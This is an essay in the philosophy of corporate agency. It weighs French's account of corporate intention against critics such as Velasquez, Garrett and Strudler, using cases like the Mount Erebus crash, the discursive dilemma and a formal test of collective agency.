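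Strudler would object that the plan belongs to the people who made it. He compares a large company to a ship on which three pirates decide to turn south while the enslaved crew scrub the deck. Only the pirates turned the ship, he says, and most Volkswagen employees, who fitted windshields or served food, had no more to do with the fraud than the crew had with the turn. On French's account, however, the people who planned the fraud must have had the authority to commit the company, but the other employees need not have taken part. If the planners bypassed the authorized procedure to hide the plan, their authority is harder to establish, and it may depend on how the company makes decisions in practice, regardless of what its documents say.

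A policy can lead to wrongdoing that nobody planned. Suppose the lender pays bonuses only for a sales target that honest lending can't reach, its officers start to exaggerate applicants' incomes, and head office knows. Bratman discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a driver who squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing that she will scratch the car next to it. Bratman says she scratches the car intentionally but need not intend to scratch it, because she isn't keeping track of the scratches and wouldn't back up and try again if she happened to miss. Head office may be like the driver. If it would have been content had officers somehow reached the target honestly, it did not intend the false figures, though one might still say that it brought them about intentionally. But if it taught officers how to exaggerate incomes, and changed the method when auditors became suspicious,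 it intended the false figures.

### Policies that conflict

Suppose the lender also has a policy of matching any offer that a rival makes to an existing customer. The two policies coexist for years, until a customer whose payments would come to 43 per cent of her income brings in a rival's offer. Matching the offer would carry out one policy and refusing it would carry out the other, so either decision would count as intentional on French's 1979 test, which makes the test too easy to pass.

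French can say more by drawing on Bratman's demand for consistency. Until the customer arrived, the lender could have carried out both policies, so it may not have been irrational to have them. Now it can't, and what it does next is some evidence of whether it has intentions at all. Contradictory rules can stay in a manual indefinitely without consequence, but in a lender that has plans, somebody refers the case upward, a committee decides which policy takes priority, and later cases follow that decision. If the credit department kept refusing such customers while the sales department kept accepting them, and no one tried to reconcile the two, it would be more natural to attribute an intention to each department than to the lender.

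Some conflicts are only apparent. In the 1984 paper Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is a sensible way to improve his chances, so he is not irrational. Bratman concludes that he does not intend to hit each target, though if he hits one through skill, he hits it intentionally. A lender that pays two teams to develop rival products, knowing that it will launch only one, is in a similar position. It intends each team to try, and those intentions are consistent.

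### Mount Erebus and responsive adjustment

A standing policy can also contribute to a disaster that nobody intended. *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (French, 1984) discusses Air New Zealand flight TE-901, a sightseeing flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica on 28 November 1979, killing all 257 people on board. The airline blamed the pilot. A Royal Commission found that about six hours before the flight, the airline's Flight Operations Division had changed the coordinates for the plane's navigation computer. The change moved the end of the route 27 miles east, so that the plane's path led into the mountain instead of over the open water of McMurdo Sound. Nobody told the crew, who probably never recognized the slope in front of them because of a trick of the light called a whiteout.

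The Commission attributed the mistake more to the airline's procedures than to the people who made it. Flight Operations kept no written records of its decisions, and the airline had a general policy against written memoranda. French accepts that nobody intended the crash and denies that a policy of communicating by word of mouth amounts to a willingness to let a crash happen.

Under French's principle of responsive adjustment, a person can be blamed for an earlier harm because they failed to change afterwards. The principle applies only if the person intentionally carries on in a way that is likely to cause the harm again and has no excuse such as incapacity. French imagines a man called Sebastian who unintentionally gets drunk and damages his neighbour's property with his car. If Sebastian later learns what he did and deliberately goes out to get drunk again, he becomes morally responsible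 for the earlier damage. According to French, the new intention includes the old behaviour, because Sebastian, given what he remembers, can't claim that he intended only to get drunk and not to get drunk *again*.

Air New Zealand stopped its Antarctic flights after the crash, but French reported in 1984 that it still defended its procedures and that Flight Operations worked as it had before. He concludes that the airline intended to continue with its defective procedures and is therefore morally responsible for the crash. He contrasts the airline with the Sharp Corporation of Australia, which advertised its microwave ovens as approved by a standards body that had no standards for microwave ovens. The sales manager didn't know this, and the company's procedure didn't require him to ask the technical staff, who would have known. Sharp changed the procedure, so French clears the company of moral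 responsibility.

None of this shows that Air New Zealand intended the crash, as French acknowledges, because later events cannot make an earlier act intentional. He nearly contradicts this in a footnote about Sharp, where he writes that if the company had failed to change its procedures, someone would have had a clear ground for calling the false advertisement an intentional corporate action. On his own principle, that failure would have been a ground only for blaming Sharp.

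The airline's later conduct is better evidence of a later intention than of one it had before the crash. Back then, communicating by word of mouth might have been little more than the chief executive's habit. The airline's choice to keep the practice after the Commission had set out the case against it makes it look like a settled policy in Bratman's sense. But if the airline's executives sincerely believed that the pilot was at fault, the airline intended to go on communicating that way without intending to continue a practice it believed had killed 257 people. Sebastian can't say anything similar, because he knows he was drunk.

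It is also doubtful that a later intention includes an earlier act just because the word "again" applies. A woman who returns to a restaurant where she once spilled wine on a stranger intends to eat there again, but her intention doesn't include the spill. French would say that her case is different because eating there is unlikely to lead to another spill. If so, the risk of another accident and the warning Air New Zealand had received justify blaming the airline, and they would do so even if it had kept its old procedures through inertia, without forming any intention about them.

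## Reading intention from the pattern of an organization's behaviour

When the lender with the debt limit found that applicants were hiding their debts, it bought credit reports and rewrote its application form. Those responses were better evidence of what it intended than its manual was. Some philosophers go further and hold that such a pattern of behaviour makes an organization an agent. On this view, a decision structure matters because it produces the pattern, and an organization that behaved the same way without a chart or recognition rules would have the same intentions.

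The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Suppose a supermarket chain has for years tried to open a shop wherever its main rival was about to build one. A landowner who hears that the rival has permission to build in his town expects a call from the chain. He reasons that the chain wants to keep its rival out, will soon learn of the permission and will see that his field is the best site. He doesn't need to know who works in the chain's property department or how it approves purchases.

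French relied on the idea that companies are intentional systems but did little to develop it. In 1998 William Weaver used Dennett's work to defend French, arguing that companies are in many important ways indistinguishable from human beings. But Dennett's test can give different results from French's. A vote might pass French's procedural and policy tests but have no effect on what the company did, which would make it useless for prediction. And if a company cheats its customers for years in breach of its official policy, the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it means to cheat.

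Successfully predicting an organization's behaviour by ascribing intentions to it doesn't show that it literally has them, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a common view that the beliefs and desires ascribed to groups are mere fictions. Fictions can be useful, as when a gardener predicts where ivy will grow by supposing that it wants light, without believing that it wants anything.

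In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit look for more than predictability. They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. The supermarket chain seems to qualify, because its planning reports represent where the rival is building, its expansion targets motivate it, and its purchasing procedure turns the two into bids for land. The members need not share these beliefs or desires. As Strudler explains, List and Pettit hold that the group agent supervenes on its members, meaning it can't change unless they do. A tomato's colour depends on its molecules in the same way, although the colour is not itself a molecule.

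Kendy Hess gives structure a larger role. On her account, a company's structure embodies a rational point of view, roughly a set of commitments about what is true and what is worth pursuing, and the company can act on it. For example, the chain might be committed to the view that shoppers care more about price than freshness, because its bonuses, delivery schedules and supplier contracts are all set up as if this were true. The chain could have this commitment even if every manager privately thought the opposite and nobody had ever written it down. But a shortage of refrigerated lorries might also explain the delivery schedules. One way to decide between the two explanations is to ask what the chain would do if it had more lorries.

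### A conclusion that every director rejects

Pettit's best-known argument that a group's attitudes can differ from its members' is the discursive dilemma, which he took from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. For example, the three directors of a firm that makes electric heaters might agree that the firm should recall a heater if, and only if, it has a dangerous fault, a recall would fix the fault, and the firm can afford one.

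| | Is the fault dangerous? | Would a recall fix it? | Can the firm afford it? | Should the firm recall the heater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sato | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tran | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but each director rejects one premise and therefore opposes the recall. If they vote on the recall itself, it loses by three votes to none. The firm is then on record as accepting all three premises but refusing the recall that follows from them. The directors could avoid this by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever conclusion follows. The firm would then recall the heater, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

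In 2002 List and Pettit proved a general result about groups that vote on logically connected questions. Suppose a voting rule counts all members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Some combinations of answers will then leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views, even if every member is consistent. To avoid this, a group has to give up something, such as the principle that it believes whatever most of its members believe.

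Pettit takes the dilemma to show that a company can have beliefs and purposes that nobody could systematically derive from those its members hold independently. He concludes that a group agent must exist to have them. The example does refute one simple form of reduction, according to which "the firm thinks it should recall the heater" means that most of the directors think so.

The dilemma doesn't refute every form of reductionism. Anyone who knew the directors' nine answers about the premises and the rule for combining them could work out the firm's conclusion. A reductionist can also say that each director, in accepting the procedure, intended the firm to do whatever the premises required. The recall would then carry out an intention that all three directors had, even though none of them would have chosen a recall. Kirk Ludwig, whom Strudler cites, denies that the dilemma establishes any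 distinct group agent. Strudler accepts Pettit's claim that there is a group agent but objects that the argument doesn't settle who belongs to it. It might consist of the three directors or include everyone who works for the firm.

A single vote also gives the firm only a conclusion, and whether the firm *intends* to recall the heater depends on what happens next, such as whether anyone orders replacement parts or writes to customers. The directors might notice that they all oppose the recall and abandon the procedure. If they did this whenever they disliked the result, the firm would have no settled view apart from theirs. Ruiz could also prevent the recall by falsely answering that the fault isn't dangerous, so that this premise lost by two votes to one. The firm's recorded belief about the fault would then result from her tactics and would be a poor guide to how the firm would treat the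 next faulty heater.

### A mathematical test

It can be hard to tell whether a group behaves like one agent or an observer is reading too much into what it does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a mathematical test that ascribes agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their main concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has, but their definitions apply to groups of any kind.

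Their models contain both events, such as a salesman's offer and the profit it brings, and the mechanisms that govern them, such as the salesman's strategy for making offers. Mechanisms can respond to one another. For example, if the company changes its bonus scheme, the salesman may change his strategy. A solution of the model is a set of mechanisms in which each is a response to all the others. One kind of solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

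A mechanism counts as an agent relative to a standard of rationality and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response as the standard. Whatever the other mechanisms *c* are, the agent must adopt a strategy *s* that maximizes its expected utility, E(U | *s*, *c*). The test therefore covers what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise. Any mechanism passes if the utility function gives every outcome the same score, so they define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts.

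To apply this to a group, one compares a detailed model, which has a mechanism for each member, with a simple model, which has one mechanism for the whole group. One also needs a translation that turns what the members do into what the group does, and changes in the detailed model into changes in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that the translation covers,

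P(translated outcome | *y*) = P*(outcome | translation of *y*),

where P gives the probabilities in the detailed model and P* those in the simple one. In other words, making a change in the detailed model and translating the result gives the same prediction as translating the change first and making it in the simple model. If the models have several solutions, the two sets of predictions must match. The group acts like one agent if the simple model passes this test and the group's mechanism in it is an agent.

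One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is the actor-critic, a common design for a learning program. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ones, so neither aims at the reward itself. Suppose one action has a 26 per cent chance of a reward and another has 66 per cent. The critic learns these figures and the actor chooses the second action. If the chances change to 74 and 34 per cent, the critic updates its predictions and the actor switches to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent maximizing the real reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. Similarly, Gulf's executives might together have served an aim that none of them had.

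Their other main example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much pollution, *q*, to produce. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Given what the other countries do, such an agent would choose *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

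Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested the simple model's predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with those of a baseline that ignored the interventions.

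They did this for three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level of pollution that maximizes the sum of their utilities. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
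|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative, because median voting was not guaranteed to fit the model. Under the random dictator rule, a rational person makes each decision, but it is usually a different person with different preferences. Treating the country as one agent then gives worse predictions than ignoring the interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a translation for that rule, so it doesn't prove that no translation exists. But it would be similarly hard to attribute lasting aims to a company whose direction depended on which manager was on duty.

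A group can pass this test without having any aims beyond those of its members. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a country's preferences are the sum of its citizens' preferences, which a reductionist can accept. The actor-critic system is a harder case for the reductionist, because neither the actor nor the critic aims at what the whole system pursues.

Sharing a goal is not enough to pass the test either. In another of their examples, two agents with the same utility function must each choose between two options. They could be two departments of a company choosing software, which score 2 if both use the new program, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. If both use the old program, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both would choose the new program. The two departments therefore don't count as one agent if each only makes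 its best response to what the other is doing, but they do if each correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. If no member's strategy responds to changes elsewhere in the system, the group's behaviour won't respond either, provided that the translation keeps all the information on which the group's action depends. An office that stamps forms in the same way whatever happens outside therefore wouldn't be a non-trivial agent, however elaborate its organizational chart.

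They don't claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-directed behaviour. Their models describe equilibria and leave out the learning that leads to them, although an organization may spend much of its time adjusting. They chose simplicity over realism in the voting example, and they discuss groups of language-model agents without testing any. They also say that any further limits on the translation must come from the context. This matters a great deal for attributing intentions, because an ingenious enough translation might make almost any group look like an agent.

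### Whether the standard is too permissive

Jørgensen and colleagues mention several groups that one might intuitively regard as collective agents, including a school of fish avoiding a predator, a market of buyers and sellers, and even pollinating insects together with flowering plants. Many people would conclude that the standard is too permissive rather than accept that bees and flowers jointly intend anything.

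John Danley made a similar objection to French. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, Danley thought French was equivocating on the word "intend", because French claimed to be using it in the ordinary way, but companies intend things in a very different sense from people. Danley argued that plants, animals and machines, such as a chess computer, could also have intentions in this new sense.

This example would not have troubled Dennett, who used a chess-playing computer himself in 1971. Someone playing against it does well to assume that it wants to win and can see that her bishop is undefended. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can add that "intend" means the same thing for a person, a company and a chess computer. If an intention is a state that settles what to do and guides later conduct, all three can have one. They differ in how much else they can do. The computer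 can't give up chess or throw a game in return for a favour, whereas a company can leave one business for another or accept losses for ten years to ruin a competitor. Danley could reply that the machine and the company both lack something that people have, and that a wider range of behaviour doesn't supply it. That reply leads to the dispute over whether a company's intentions are intrinsic to it or only as-if.

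Functionalists could also restrict the standard by ascribing intentions only where no simpler explanation predicts as well. We don't need to ascribe to a falling rock a desire to reach the ground, because gravity predicts its path. The price of wheat may return to its old level without the market having any aim, because the aims of buyers and sellers explain the change. For the supermarket chain, there may be no explanation as simple as its wish to keep its rival out. But this restriction is awkward for French, because it means that the more rigidly an organization follows its formal rules, the less use there is for ascribing intentions to it. If a lender's officers apply the 40 per cent limit mechanically, for example, one can predict its refusals from the rule alone.

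Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations, unlike fish and chess computers, are conversable agents, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do. He means partly that spokespersons can commit a company. In a passage Strudler quotes, Pettit says that the other members treat a spokesperson's words as attitudes they have to live up to. If the supermarket chain promises a council that it won't build in the town and then bids for a site there, the council can hold it to its word. Strudler doubts that employees commit themselves to anything so broad. An electrician at Volkswagen accepts orders about wiring but could reasonably object if her superiors told her to serve lunch.

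Thomas Donaldson was among those who rejected French's step from intention to moral agency. Lammer-Heindel (2013), in *How Should We Interpret Institutional Duty-Claims?*, explains that a moral agent also needs access to reasons that would justify what it does and the ability to act on them. If intention does not imply moral agency, a permissive account of intention is easier to accept, because one can say that a chess computer intends to take a bishop without holding it to moral standards.

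People readily attribute intentions to companies but are more reluctant to attribute feelings to them. In a 2008 study, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, report that the sentence about Acme intending to release a product averaged 6.6, while the one about it feeling excruciating pain averaged 2.7. Acme regretting a decision scored 6.1, but Acme "feeling regret" scored only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe mental states to companies except where those states require conscious experience. Sytsma and Machery got similar results when they repeated part of the study, with 6.5 for intending and 1.6 for pain, but they suggested that people may reject talk of a company's pain because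 a company can't behave as someone in pain does. Their respondents gave only 1.2 to Acme eating a burrito, which a company can't do either. A sentence can also sound natural without being literally true of the company. Acme building a factory scored 6.7, although a speaker might mean only that its managers had hired builders. *The Group Knobe Effect* describes later experiments on this problem and concludes that people do not think of a group's intentions as simply those of its members. This is evidence of what people mean when they attribute intentions to groups, but they could still be mistaken about companies.

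## Whether the intentions belong to those who design and run the structure

People drew up the company's organization chart and wrote its policies, and other people apply them. A reductionist can argue that once we know what all these people intended, there is nothing left for the company to intend. He can say that "the company intends to close the plant" is a short report about whichever people settled the matter, and that the structure is their instrument. He doesn't have to say that a company intends whatever most of its members intend, which the directors' vote on the heater refutes. A will works in a similar way. If a woman leaves her house to her niece, an executor and a solicitor carry out her instructions after her death. The will binds people she never met, but the intention that the niece should have the house was hers alone.

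A company's designers write its rules and policies, like the woman who made the will, and its operators hold positions under those rules and act on them, like the executor. When X, Y and Z vote for the uranium cartel for private reasons, the company's supposed aim of limiting competition isn't something these operators want, but whoever made profit Gulf's policy may have wanted exactly such decisions. When a board fixes prices in breach of company policy, the operators intend something the designers opposed. In a doctoral dissertation, Salviato similarly distinguishes responsibility for direct involvement in wrongdoing from structural responsibility tied to how the corporation is set up.

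A sensible reductionist will appeal to both the designers and the operators, and pick out in each case the people whose intentions explain what happened. Pettit objects that we can treat what a club does as what its members do, but there is no class of members with which we can identify a corporation in the same way. He concludes that we can hardly avoid speaking of the corporation as a separate entity. But "the press has turned against the minister" may refer to different journalists on different occasions, and nobody infers that the press is a separate entity with its own attitude to the minister. A case in which neither the designers nor the operators had the relevant intention is a more serious difficulty for the reductionist.

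### Where corporate acts begin

Manuel Velasquez became the best-known critic of French on this point. Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, holds that responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom it "originates", meaning the agent who formed the intention or plan and carried it out by moving a body under his direct control. A company has no mind in which to form an intention and no body under its direct control, so its acts originate in human beings. Velasquez was writing about responsibility, but Hasnas (2012), in *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander*, quotes a passage in which Velasquez applies the same condition to intention. Velasquez writes that an act is intentional only if it carries out an intention formed in the mind of the agent whose bodily movements bring it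 about.

This seems to favour the operators, who sign the letters. But a woman who pays a gunman intends the death even though he pulls the trigger. Velasquez can say that she brought about the death by her own movements when she handed over the money, and he allows that an agent may have the help of others. If so, someone who writes a rule can also bring things about through clerks who apply it thirty years later.

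Velasquez's argument probably depends more on direct control than on having a body. A paralysed man who moves a cursor through a brain implant acts intentionally without moving a limb. A company has no such control over its employees, because they understand their instructions and can refuse them. French could accept this, since he claimed that X's raising his hand is part of Gulf's voting, not that Gulf moves X's hand. To refute him, Velasquez needs the further premise that an act can belong only to someone with direct control over the movements involved, which French denies.

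In a 1991 essay, Larry May used the idea of vicarious action to explain how a company might act without a body. He defined an action as vicarious when one party performs it but we attribute it to another, because the other delegated it. If a solicitor signs a lease for a tenant, for example, the tenant has taken the lease. This shows how a company could act through its employees, but not how it could intend anything. The tenant intended to take the lease before she instructed her solicitor, and the delegation only passed that intention on. A company in her position would also need an intention before anyone acted for it. May thought that a company has no intentions without those of its shareholders, most of whom know nothing about its daily decisions.

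Kirk Ludwig explains how someone can act on a group's behalf even if the group is not an agent distinct from its members. His main example in "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014) is a spokesperson whose announcement counts as the group's. Only the spokesperson speaks, which seems to refute the view that a group does something only when all its members contribute. Ludwig replies that she is a spokesperson only because the members accept an arrangement under which her announcement counts as theirs, and that they contribute by accepting it. The announcement therefore expresses only the members' agency.

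On this account, the three executives are proxies, and redescribing their vote as Gulf's decision adds no new agent. This answers the redescription part of French's argument well. But people who agree to let someone speak for them need not intend what she announces. If a union's spokesperson calls a strike that half the members oppose, the union has called a strike, but it would be odd to say that those members intended one. The proxy account therefore explains whose act the announcement is more easily than it explains whose intention the announcement expresses.

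### Division and as-if intention

Structuralists, who locate a company's intentions in its decision structure, often argue that because a company can have an intention that none of its members has, it must be distinct from them. In a 2003 article, Velasquez traced this argument to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. The argument assumes that if a company were only its members, each of them would share its properties. But a choir can sing a four-part chord, which no singer can do alone, and the choir may still be nothing more than its singers.

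Velasquez is right that the argument fails as it stands. But we can say what each singer contributes to the chord, while none of the six managers behind the deceptive advertisement had even a small share of an intention to deceive. Velasquez therefore also has to claim that the company had no real intention to deceive either.

He calls the intentions that people attribute to groups metaphorical, or "as-if", in contrast to the intrinsic intentions of human beings. He holds that every such attribution is either descriptive, like the gardener's talk of what ivy wants, or prescriptive. A board's announcement that "the company intends to leave the diesel market" might be prescriptive, since the board is telling the staff what to work towards.

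In the passages Hasnas quotes, Velasquez argues that no procedure or policy, however complex, can turn a metaphorical intention into a real one. He holds that intentions, beliefs and desires are by definition things one can be conscious of, so an organization that had them would need a single field of awareness to hold them, and no organization has one. French had already partly conceded the point when he turned to plans in 1996, writing that corporations "cannot, in any normal sense, desire and believe."

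Velasquez's definition doesn't require people to be conscious of their intentions all the time. A woman who intends to retire in June still intends to while she is asleep, because she can bring the intention to mind. A functionalist would say it is an intention because of its effect on what she does, and a company's plan can have similar effects. Velasquez would say this resemblance is a reason to speak metaphorically of a company's intentions. Examining companies more closely can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what an intention is.

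Michael Keeley reached a similar conclusion in 1981 without relying so heavily on consciousness. He distinguished three things that people call an organization's goals: the outcomes people want for it, the outcomes it intends itself, and the consequences of what its members jointly do. Students may want a college to teach them, its staff may want it to employ them, and its activities may raise rents nearby, all without the college wanting anything. Keeley granted that a decision structure may identify which behaviour is the organization's, but he thought it "a large leap" from producing an effect to intending it. Organization theorists had already worried about this inference. In 1964 Herbert Simon warned against treating the organization as a being above its members with goals of its own.

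Keeley's distinction exposes a weakness in French's 1979 policy test. Gulf's profit policy might only record what shareholders and directors wanted for Gulf. French must show that the policy guided Gulf's decisions in a way that those people's wants don't explain.

In 2006, Denis Arnold tried to explain corporate intentions without treating them as metaphors or positing a group mind. According to Hasnas, he argued that a company's intentions are the shared intentions of individuals, integrated by the decision structure. He adopted Bratman's account of shared intention, on which each party intends the joint activity, their more detailed plans fit together, and all of them know this. David Rönnegard replied that a company would then have an intention only if every member shared it, which almost never happens. Arnold could answer that only some members need to share it, but he would then have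 to explain why their intention is the company's. Either way, his defence concedes much to the reductionist, because it makes corporate intentions real by building them out of people's intentions.

### A rule whose authors are dead

Suppose that in 1958 three directors of a home insurer made a rule against insuring any house without a number, because the firm's inspectors worked from street directories and kept losing whole days looking for houses that had only names. The directors have since died, and the firm stopped inspecting houses in 1985. Its clerks still return every application that has no house number. None of them knows the reason for the rule, and the present directors have never heard of it. In 2004 a housing association built an estate for 900 families, most of them refugees, and gave the houses names instead of numbers. The firm has refused every family that applied, and nobody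 at the firm has noticed that these applicants have anything in common.

The dead directors did intend the firm to refuse houses without numbers, even though they never thought of this estate, just as the lender's managers never thought of beekeepers. To that extent, the reduction to designers succeeds, but it explains the firm's present refusals poorly. The directors wanted to save the inspectors' time, and they would presumably have dropped the rule in 1985 had they been alive. If the firm intends anything by refusing unnumbered houses today, its intention isn't theirs. The reductionist should say that people once had an intention and that its effects have outlasted it.

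The operators' intentions are real and current, but very limited. A clerk intends to return any form that has an empty box because that is her job. Strudler describes Bratman's distinction between people in an organization's "kernel", who share a policy in favour of its rules, and people in the "penumbra", who follow the rules for reasons that the kernel gives them, such as needing to do the job to be paid. The clerk belongs to the penumbra. But in this case nobody in the kernel supports this particular rule, except in the general sense of wanting the staff to follow the manual.

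Whether the firm itself intends to refuse unnumbered houses depends, as with the lender, on how it would respond if something interfered with the rule. If applicants began to write "1" in the box and the clerks accepted it, the firm would hardly differ from the museum's lending manual, except that it has clerks. If a supervisor started checking the numbers against a map, the firm would have more of a policy. But then a living person would intend to enforce the rule, and the firm's intention could again be reduced to those of its operators, although she wouldn't know what the rule was for.

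No one at the firm intended to refuse insurance to refugees. The directors could not have foreseen it, and the clerks were unaware of it. A structuralist should not attribute that intention to the firm either, because none of its policies mentions refugees or depends on a belief about them. The firm did not exclude refugees intentionally, just as Hamlet did not kill Polonius intentionally. Such an unforeseen result may show that a company can *do* something that none of its people intended, but it does not support the claim that the company intended it.

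Calling the exclusion a function of the system would also be misleading. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but on a common account only the pumping is their function, because it explains why animals have hearts. The refusals on the estate are a consequence, in Keeley's terms, because they do not help explain why the firm still has its rule, which survives through inertia.

The structuralist can improve the case by supposing that the estate floods often and that the firm reviews its rules every year, dropping any that lose more in premiums than they save in claims. The staff who run the review look only at the totals. The rule about house numbers now survives because it keeps out the estate's expensive houses, so keeping them out is a function of the rule, even though nobody knows this. Suppose also that if the association numbered its houses, the review would lead the firm to another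 rule with the same effect, perhaps about the age of the drains. The firm would then be adjusting its means to an end that no living person had in mind.

A functionalist could reasonably say that this firm intends to avoid those houses. A reductionist will answer that the people who set up the review intended the firm to avoid any unprofitable business, and that this general intention covers the estate. The reductionist has a point, but the general intention explains the firm's particular choices much less well than a description of what it has been excluding. Neither has any reason to say that the firm intends to avoid *refugees*, since the review would have the same result if bankers lived on the flooded estate.

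### Turnover and the reasons of an office

Structuralists also argue that a policy can outlast everyone who voted for it, so it can't simply be the intention of those people. The philosopher Patricia Werhane went further and suggested that a policy might emerge without anyone having much influence on it. It passes from one committee to the next, and each inherits the results of earlier discussions and changes little. Her example was the telephone company AT&T, which discriminated against women and minorities until 1973.

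Garrett's *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility* re-examines the case of the company accused of discriminating in promotions. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission set out its findings in a 300-page report, backed by 30,000 pages of statistics and documents. The company never admitted discrimination, but it paid $15 million to 15,000 people who had "possibly" suffered from its promotion practices. Werhane thought that a series of blameless individual acts could add up to an immoral corporate one. Garrett replies that later managers did not start the practice but were responsible for refusing to challenge it, and more so as the injustice became more obvious. Where a policy caused a corporate act, he would look further back for the individuals responsible, perhaps over many years.

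Tracing a policy to the people who shaped it does not show that any of them intended it. A thousand managers might each make one small change for a good reason and together produce a pattern that none of them wanted. But AT&T is a weak example of this. According to Garrett, the company advertised its low-paid operator jobs only in the "Help Wanted - Women" columns, and its recruiting brochures described the people in those jobs only as women. Whoever placed those advertisements surely meant to attract women to the jobs, even if they never thought of this as discrimination.

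Another structuralist argument concerns reasons that people have only because of their positions. Suppose a claims manager thinks a widow deserves to be paid for her flooded kitchen but turns her down because the policy excludes floods. The manager has no personal reason to refuse. French wrote in 1996 that a company's plans might differ from those that motivate the people who carry them out, and this seems to be an example. A structuralist could conclude that the reason for refusing belongs to the insurer.

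The reductionist will say that the manager has a good reason of her own, which is to do her job, and that the rules set out what the job requires. A chess player has a reason to protect a piece of wood only because she is playing chess, but the reason is still hers. This explains why the manager applied the exclusion but not why the exclusion exists. Usually some underwriter or director can explain that, and the reductionist can cite that person's intention. The argument from office is therefore strongest where no living person knows the purpose of a rule, and in the example of the house numbers, the rule may no longer have one.

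### Responsibility left over

Some philosophers argue indirectly for a separate corporate agent. They reason that if a company is to blame for a disaster, and its members together deserve less than all of the blame, another agent must bear the rest. French argued this way about the crash of a DC-10 near Paris in March 1974. The manufacturer, McDonnell-Douglas, knew that the plane's doors were defective, and work records stamped by three inspectors falsely showed that the doors had been modified. French attributed the crash less to the inspectors than to lax inspection procedures, and held that the individual responsibilities did not "add up to" responsibility for the crash.

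Garrett replies that people establish procedures and pass them on. Two of the three inspectors denied under questioning that they had used their stamps to certify the doors as modified, so their superiors may have approved the plane without checking. Somebody also agreed to Turkish Airlines' demand to have its planes in operation within twelve weeks, when airlines normally took about two years to introduce a wide-bodied jet. It may be hard to identify everyone at fault, and some of them may have left by the time a court makes the company pay. That affects who pays, but those who left are still partly responsible for what they did.

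Garrett still counts companies as agents in a secondary sense, because they resemble human beings. He holds that people in a company adjust their intentions and plans to one another, and that this yields something more like human intention than like the undirected workings of a market. But he argues that if we may redescribe individuals' acts as the company's, we may also redescribe the company's acts as theirs. On this view, a company can't know more or be able to do more than its people collectively, and it can't deserve any blame that none of them deserves.

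The six managers collectively had all the information that would have shown the advertisement to be deceptive, but they never put it together. Under Garrett's principle, the company can have that knowledge, but it doesn't follow that anyone, or the company, used it to deceive. His view does remove one reason for believing in corporate intentions, because someone who accepts it can no longer argue that any blame left over after individuals are blamed must belong to a separate agent who intended the harm.

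### Whether a corporate agent would be redundant

Strudler asks what a corporate agent would add even if one existed. If Volkswagen is simply its management, anyone who has blamed the management for the emissions fraud adds nothing by also blaming Volkswagen. For corporate agency to mean anything more, its defenders must include ordinary employees in the agent, but Strudler denies that most employees have the right connection to what their leaders do. He compares his argument to one by the philosopher Trenton Merricks, who held that we should believe in ordinary physical objects only if they cause something that their microscopic particles don't.

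This argument about blame is weaker when applied to intention. If "Volkswagen intended to deceive the regulators" means that its management did, the sentence is still true, though it repeats what we already knew. This reading also doesn't reduce the company's intention to those of individual managers. Strudler concedes for the sake of argument that groups can be agents, and a group of managers might reach a conclusion that each of them rejects. French could therefore keep most of his account of how Gulf decides and give up only the claim that everyone on the organizational chart is part of the agent that intends.

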